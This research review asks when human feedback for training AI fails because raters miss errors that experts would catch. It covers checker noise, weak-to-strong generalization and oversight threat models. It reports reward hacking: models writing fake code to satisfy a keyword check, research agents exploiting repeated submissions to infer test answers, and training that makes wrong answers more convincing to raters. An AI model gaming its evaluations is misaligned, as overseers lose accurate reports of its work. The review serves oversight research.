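*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested how well models identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. GPT-5.5 matched the reference labels in 95.6% of all cases, but in only 66.1% of those where strong models' answers had differed from the label and reviewers had kept it. Some of this drop is expected, because the researchers selected these cases for disagreement with the label. When meanings were grouped into broader categories, models were right on about 88% of the same cases, which suggests that many of the disagreements concerned very fine distinctions.

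When experts cannot settle on one verdict, Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range. Suppose that of 100 answers, 50 are clearly correct, 30 clearly wrong and 20 open to dispute. The share of correct answers is then between 50% and 70%. If raters approve 65% of the answers, their approval rate could be from 15 points above the correct share to 5 points below it.

Agreement among models is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because models can share a mistake. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, compared six models' labels for tutors' remarks with labels that two education experts had agreed on. The models' combined labels scored 0.30 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, in the categories where the models disagreed most, and still only 0.66 where they disagreed least. Models from different companies disagreed more than models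 from the same company, so a panel drawn from several companies should reveal more of the hard cases.

A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to which cases divide experts. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), models searched French court decisions for implicit references to laws. Their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high on passages that had divided legal experts, yet they were no less confident there.

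### A measurement across levels of difficulty

A stronger design would use tasks that become steadily harder for people but always have an exact check, such as formal proofs or puzzles with a known solution. Researchers could then see how ratings and expert verdicts change as the experts begin to fail. They would sort the tasks in advance by how long a specialist needs to check an answer, and collect outputs from the same model before and after training on the ratings of hurried non-specialists. The control would be a third version trained for equally long on the exact check, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

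Non-experts with little time, specialists with little time, and specialists with a full day would all judge the same outputs. No one would judge two versions of an answer to the same question. The researchers would draw outputs at random, because choosing the best one is itself a rating and can favour a convincing error. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, a person chose the best of several attempts for some research problems.

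The table gives invented false positive rates before and after training, on tasks that both versions got wrong.

| Time a specialist needs to check | Non-specialist, 30 minutes | Specialist, 30 minutes | Specialist, one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 40% → 50% | 20% → 25% | 5% → 5% |
| A day | 55% → 70% | 45% → 60% | 10% → 12% |
| A month | 60% → 80% | 55% → 75% | 45% → 65% |

Specialists given a day would notice most of the extra errors that hurried raters accept on tasks that take a day to check, but not on tasks that take a month. The specialists accept 45 wrong outputs in 100 before training and 65 after it, while the non-specialists accept 60 and 80. If the non-specialists approve every wrong output that the specialists approve, then judged by the specialists' verdicts they accept 15 wrong outputs in 100 both before and after training. The measured gap stays the same even though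 the non-specialists accept 20 more wrong outputs in 100, an increase that only the exact check can detect.

The same experiment could test the substitutes for expert verdicts. Researchers could compare the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for natural ones, and count the wrong answers that the models agree on. This would show which substitutes start to fail as tasks get harder, and whether they overestimate or underestimate the gap.

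To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, researchers need about 390 wrong outputs from each version. With three levels of difficulty and one verdict per output, the day-long checks in the last column alone would take about 2,300 days of specialists' time. Detecting a 20-point rise takes only about a quarter as many outputs, so a first study could look for large effects and run the day-long checks on a random subset.

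### From checkable tasks to other tasks

Even a clear trend on checkable tasks might not continue. Raters' false positive rate could rise slowly while they can still follow part of an argument, then jump once they can follow none of it. Researchers can test for this by using the easier levels to predict the results at the hardest level before looking at them. A successful prediction would support extrapolating to somewhat harder tasks of the same kind, but not to other kinds.

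Results from mathematics don't show whether the gap is larger or smaller in fields without an exact check. When a task has an exact check, developers can train on it, which rewards correct answers even when raters can't recognise them. In strategy or policy advice, developers may have little besides ratings to train on, so training could reward persuasion more and widen the gap. The gap could also be smaller in such fields, since most people know more about everyday advice than about number theory.

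Many other tasks lack the kind of agreed definition of success that Mathlib has. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the NeurIPS conference will take place in 2025. The event had a second venue in Mexico City, and reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer that omits it is complete. Someone would have to settle that question before a proof checker could be used. For a company's strategy or a new law, deciding what counts as success may take most of the effort.

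Researchers could study part of the problem by giving experts a task with a checkable answer, hiding that answer, and letting them use only the substitute methods available in fields where answers cannot be checked. They would then compare the experts' conclusions with the hidden answer. A method that fails this test deserves little trust in those fields. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, because the test covers only questions that have a definite answer.

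## What size of gap would show that feedback fails

"Feedback fails" can mean three different things, and how large a rater–expert gap is too large depends on which one is meant, so even an exact measurement of the gap would not settle the question.

- Feedback stops improving true quality. Further training on ratings raises approval but leaves correctness where it was.
- Feedback makes true quality worse. The trained model gives fewer right answers than before.
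- Feedback hides a dangerous fault. Raters approve a rare but serious error, whatever happens to average quality.

Suppose training with feedback raises a medical model's correctness from 70% to 90%, but the few dosage errors that remain now look so plausible that raters approve them. The model is better on average, but feedback has hidden a dangerous fault. If feedback instead lowers a model's correctness on pub-quiz questions from 70% to 65%, it has made the model worse without endangering anyone.

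A judgment about average quality also depends on the baseline. Suppose training on ratings takes a model from 50% to 60% correct, while training on gold labels would have taken it to 80%. The model improved on its starting point, but only by a third as much as it would have with gold labels.

### The nearest thing to a proposed number

No paper seems to have proposed how large the gap between raters and experts must be before RLHF should count as having failed. It is less clear whether any AI laboratory has set such a threshold in its safety framework or internal rules.

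The closest candidate comes from research on automatic checkers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied training in which a checker accepts or rejects each answer and sometimes errs at random. They describe the checker's quality with Youden's index:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

In their model, the share *p* of wrong answers changes at the rate

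−η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign sets the direction. Above zero, training drives out wrong answers, and random errors merely slow it down. At zero, training has no direction, and below zero, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues saw this reversal when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and added random errors to the rewards.

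Raters who approve 75% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones have a J of 0.2, which is good enough by this standard. A rater can do no better than chance on this index and still have an accuracy well above 50%. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a rater who approves everything is right 90% of the time, but J is zero and the model learns nothing from the ratings.

J can also change during training. In Wen and colleagues' study, training with the task-specific reward raised evaluators' error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%. If about half the answers were right, J fell from 0.14 to −0.17. A developer who measured J only at the start would have seen a weak but usable signal.

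The threshold of zero for J is less reliable outside the simple model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. In one, a Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

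Gupta and Joshi also report a rough threshold from *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI judges that compare answers with a reference. Training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, so even a J far above zero may not prevent harm.

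These percentages don't apply to human raters, and even for AI judges, accuracy only roughly predicts the outcome. In another study in the review, replacing a checker with a far more accurate one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

### Why overall agreement is a poor criterion

The overall rate of disagreement with experts doesn't show where the disagreements lie. Suppose raters pick the right answer in 85% of pairs on nine-tenths of prompts and in 40% on the remaining tenth. Their overall agreement with the gold label is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 40% = 80.5%. That looks respectable, given that two experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

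If the model starts with 20% wrong answers on both kinds of prompt, applying the formula for fully optimised RLHF to each kind separately gives the following shares of wrong answers.

| Optimisation pressure | Nine-tenths of prompts | Remaining tenth | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | under 1% | 65% | 7% |
| 10 | under 1% | 94% | 9% |

Training helps on average at every pressure in the table, but on the remaining tenth of prompts the model goes from usually right to nearly always wrong. If those prompts are about drug interactions, the average improvement would do little to make up for the errors.

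If a second group of raters picked the right answer in only 65% of pairs, but did so on every kind of prompt, a pressure of 10 would nearly eliminate wrong answers everywhere. Judged by overall agreement, this group would look much worse than the first. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns each kind of prompt separately. A real reward model may apply what it learned on most prompts to the rest, which could correct the raters' mistakes there.

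Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, showed that the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, scoring the answers with an exact check to which they had added errors. Random errors delayed learning. Wrongly rejecting every answer in English also only delayed it, because the models found ways around the rule, such as answering in Chinese.

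Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the check accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly but stopped improving early. When the word was "python", they learned to write what looked like code, followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi, correctness ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the exact check.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how well answers containing each word initially scored on the exact check. When these answers are worse than average, rewarding them teaches the model a bad habit if they are common, but they tend to disappear before doing harm if they are rare.

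In another test, one check accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one, and a second check accepted only those on one side. The second check made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models trained with it ended up worse, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A developer choosing between the two checks by their early error rate would have picked the more harmful one.

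The task was simple and the errors were artificial, so the experiment can't show how often human ratings contain such patterns. But a rater who approves anything written in a confident tone would make the same kind of error as the check that looked for a word.

### Rising approval, weak spots and growing gaps

Approval that rises while correctness stays level is direct evidence that feedback has stopped improving true quality, provided the model could still have improved, which a control run trained on an exact check can test. This pattern doesn't by itself show that training did harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete program tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems practically unchanged. Wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps.

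Developers see approval and correctness diverge only after training. Before training, they can look for a class of tasks on which raters prefer the worse answer. In the simplest case, feedback fails on that class if raters choose the worse answer more than 50% of the time, though Shapira and colleagues' covariance condition is more exact when answers vary in how strongly raters favour them.

Choosing the classes is difficult because, if researchers divide the prompts in enough ways, chance alone will produce a group on which raters seem to do worse than 50%. Researchers should therefore choose the classes in advance, or confirm a suspicious one on new prompts. Either way, they will miss any class that nobody thought to test. Estimating the raters' preference to within 5 points takes about 400 pairs in each class, so testing fifty classes takes about 20,000 expert verdicts.

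For future models, the trend matters more than the present gap. Suppose unaided raters approve 20% of one model's wrong answers, and help from another AI halves this to 10%. Unaided raters then approve 45% of the next model's wrong answers, and the help now prevents 70% of those approvals. Raters with help still approve 13.5% of the wrong answers, so oversight has become worse even though the help has improved.

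Gupta and Joshi cite an AI checker with no reference answer that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the models that wrote them became stronger. Human raters' accuracy might fall less or more than this, and finding out would require an experiment across levels of difficulty, with an exact check of the answers at each level.

### Weighting errors by harm

All of these criteria count errors as if they were equally serious. A developer who cares about consequences would instead estimate, for each kind of error,

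expected harm = number of errors × share that raters approve × harm per approved error

and add up the results. Take a model that makes 500 trivial errors and one dangerous error in 10,000 outputs. Raters approve 60% of the trivial errors, which do 1 unit of harm each, and have a 50% chance of approving the dangerous one, which does 10,000. The expected harm is 300 + 5,000 = 5,300.

Training then removes 400 of the trivial errors but makes the dangerous one more convincing, so raters have a 90% chance of approving it. The expected number of approved errors falls from about 300 to 61, but the expected harm rises to 9,060. Any measure that counts all errors equally would show a large improvement.

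Rare errors are also hard to find by sampling. If experts examine *n* approved outputs and find no dangerous fault, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs, and the experts must be able to recognise every such fault. A small average gap is therefore almost no evidence against a hidden dangerous fault, so developers have to search for specific faults or plant them.

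The weights can be wrong too, because people often disagree about how harmful something is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from a set of harm ratings changed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who takes the weights from the ratings being tested could therefore build the raters' mistakes into the measure meant to catch them.

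### The case that imperfect ratings can suffice

The optimists' main argument is that judging work is usually easier than producing it. Jan Leike relied on this argument when he led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher with roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The plan required people to recognise good alignment research even if they could not have produced it themselves.

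Evaluation is sometimes harder than generation. Leike points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. A listener objected that digital signatures are hard to forge but anyone can verify them. Leike makes the narrower claim that evaluation is easier than generation in academic research, including alignment research.

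For feedback to work in the simplest formal model, raters need only prefer the right answer slightly more often than not on every class of tasks. In a post on OpenAI's approach, Leike (2022) also includes AI-assisted evaluation, alongside RLHF and automated alignment research.

The weak point is that training changes the outputs that raters judge. A referee may easily spot flaws in papers whose authors were trying to be right, but have much more trouble with papers selected from thousands because they got past referees.

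A separate reason for optimism is that a model may learn something better than the labels it receives. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, works like the share of the gap closed in sandwiching. It is 0% if the larger model only copies the small one and 100% if it reaches its ceiling.

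On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. The figure rose to nearly 80% when the researchers encouraged GPT-4 to be confident even where it disagreed with its supervisor. They suggest that a strong model can recover some of the gap because it already knows how to do the task and the weak labels need only draw that knowledge out.

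Results were poor on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, and OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges that the confidence method did not work there. Burns and colleagues also give two reasons their experiment may be too easy: the strong model had already seen how people do these tasks in human text, and future models may be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's. The weak labels were also fixed before the strong model trained on them, whereas in RLHF the model produces new outputs and training selects those that score highest.

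Later work shows that the supervisor's error rate doesn't determine how much error the student inherits. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that simple linear students drop the errors they cannot represent and keep the others. In two examples, the supervisor's average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A developer can't always tell which case applies from unlabelled data alone, and so needs some correct labels. If larger models behave similarly, a rater–expert gap of a given size could be harmless for one model and damaging for another.

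The type of task matters as well. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the strong model often did worse than its weak supervisors when test data differed from training data. Their method, which learns how much to rely on each of several supervisors, did over 30% better than the alternatives on such data.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues later had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for better training methods. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. OpenAI's method had failed on this kind of data, though both models in the experiment were small, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters.

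The 97% probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see each score, and some exploited this by keeping lucky runs or working out test answers from changes in the score. The best method did work on new mathematics and programming data. But another of the agents' methods, which had recovered 78%, gained only 0.5 points when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and that gain could be chance. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, and they tried only one simple way of doing so.

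Optimists can also point to repairs that need correct feedback for only part of the training. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact check in one of every ten training steps, models that had stopped improving early mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse took the exact check every second step. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, correct labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. These repairs all require someone who can supply correct answers.

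### The case that the errors that matter are unseen

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning helps people reach goals they can measure quickly more than goals they can't. For example, persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. As optimisation gets stronger, the measure becomes a worse guide to the goal. A police force might lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, which would create a false sense of security.

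Christiano expects people to notice such problems at first and fix the measures. Eventually, he thinks, the systems will become too complicated for people to reason about without automated help, and that help will again be optimized for something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. If so, a threshold for the rater–expert gap would be little use, because the experts' verdicts would get worse along with the ratings.

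John Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. Wentworth argues that if people can see the problems with AI, they can probably fix them. A catastrophe is therefore most likely where that process breaks down, for instance because a problem stays hidden. The sycophantic GPT-4o update fits his argument, since users could see the flattery and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

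We can use this reasoning to decide where to look for danger, but not to estimate how likely the danger is. Hidden faults could be the only ones left to worry about and still be rare. Faults can also be partly visible, and researchers can sometimes expose hidden ones by planting errors or using tasks whose answers can be checked exactly.

Good behaviour today is compatible with the pessimists' view. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, says that most current language models are fairly well aligned but that the problem is still unsolved.

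### What would count against each side

Researchers could test Leike's claim about research by collecting AI-written alignment papers, including some in which an exact check or a full replication has exposed serious flaws. They would then ask qualified reviewers to judge the papers in far less time than the work itself would take. If the reviewers, with the best available help, approved flawed papers about as often as sound ones, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A smaller failure would also be evidence against it if the failure grew with each generation of models.

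The case for weak-to-strong generalisation would be damaged if serious attempts with several methods repeatedly failed on preference data from large commercial models. A single attempt with a result within the margin of error is weak evidence.

The pessimists' claim is harder to test, because reviewers could know of no faults whether hidden faults are common or rare. A developer could store a random sample of approved outputs and have experts re-examine them two years later with much stronger tools. The pessimists' case would be weaker if the experts found hardly any serious faults that the first reviewers had missed, and no more in newer models' outputs than in older models'. The later tools might miss the same faults as the first reviewers, so part of the sample should come from tasks whose outputs can now be checked exactly but couldn't be at the time of the first review.

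Such an audit would test only whether people overlook faults in a model's answers. Christiano's wider prediction is about companies and governments that base their decisions on profit or reported security. Testing it would require evidence about what those institutions actually achieve.
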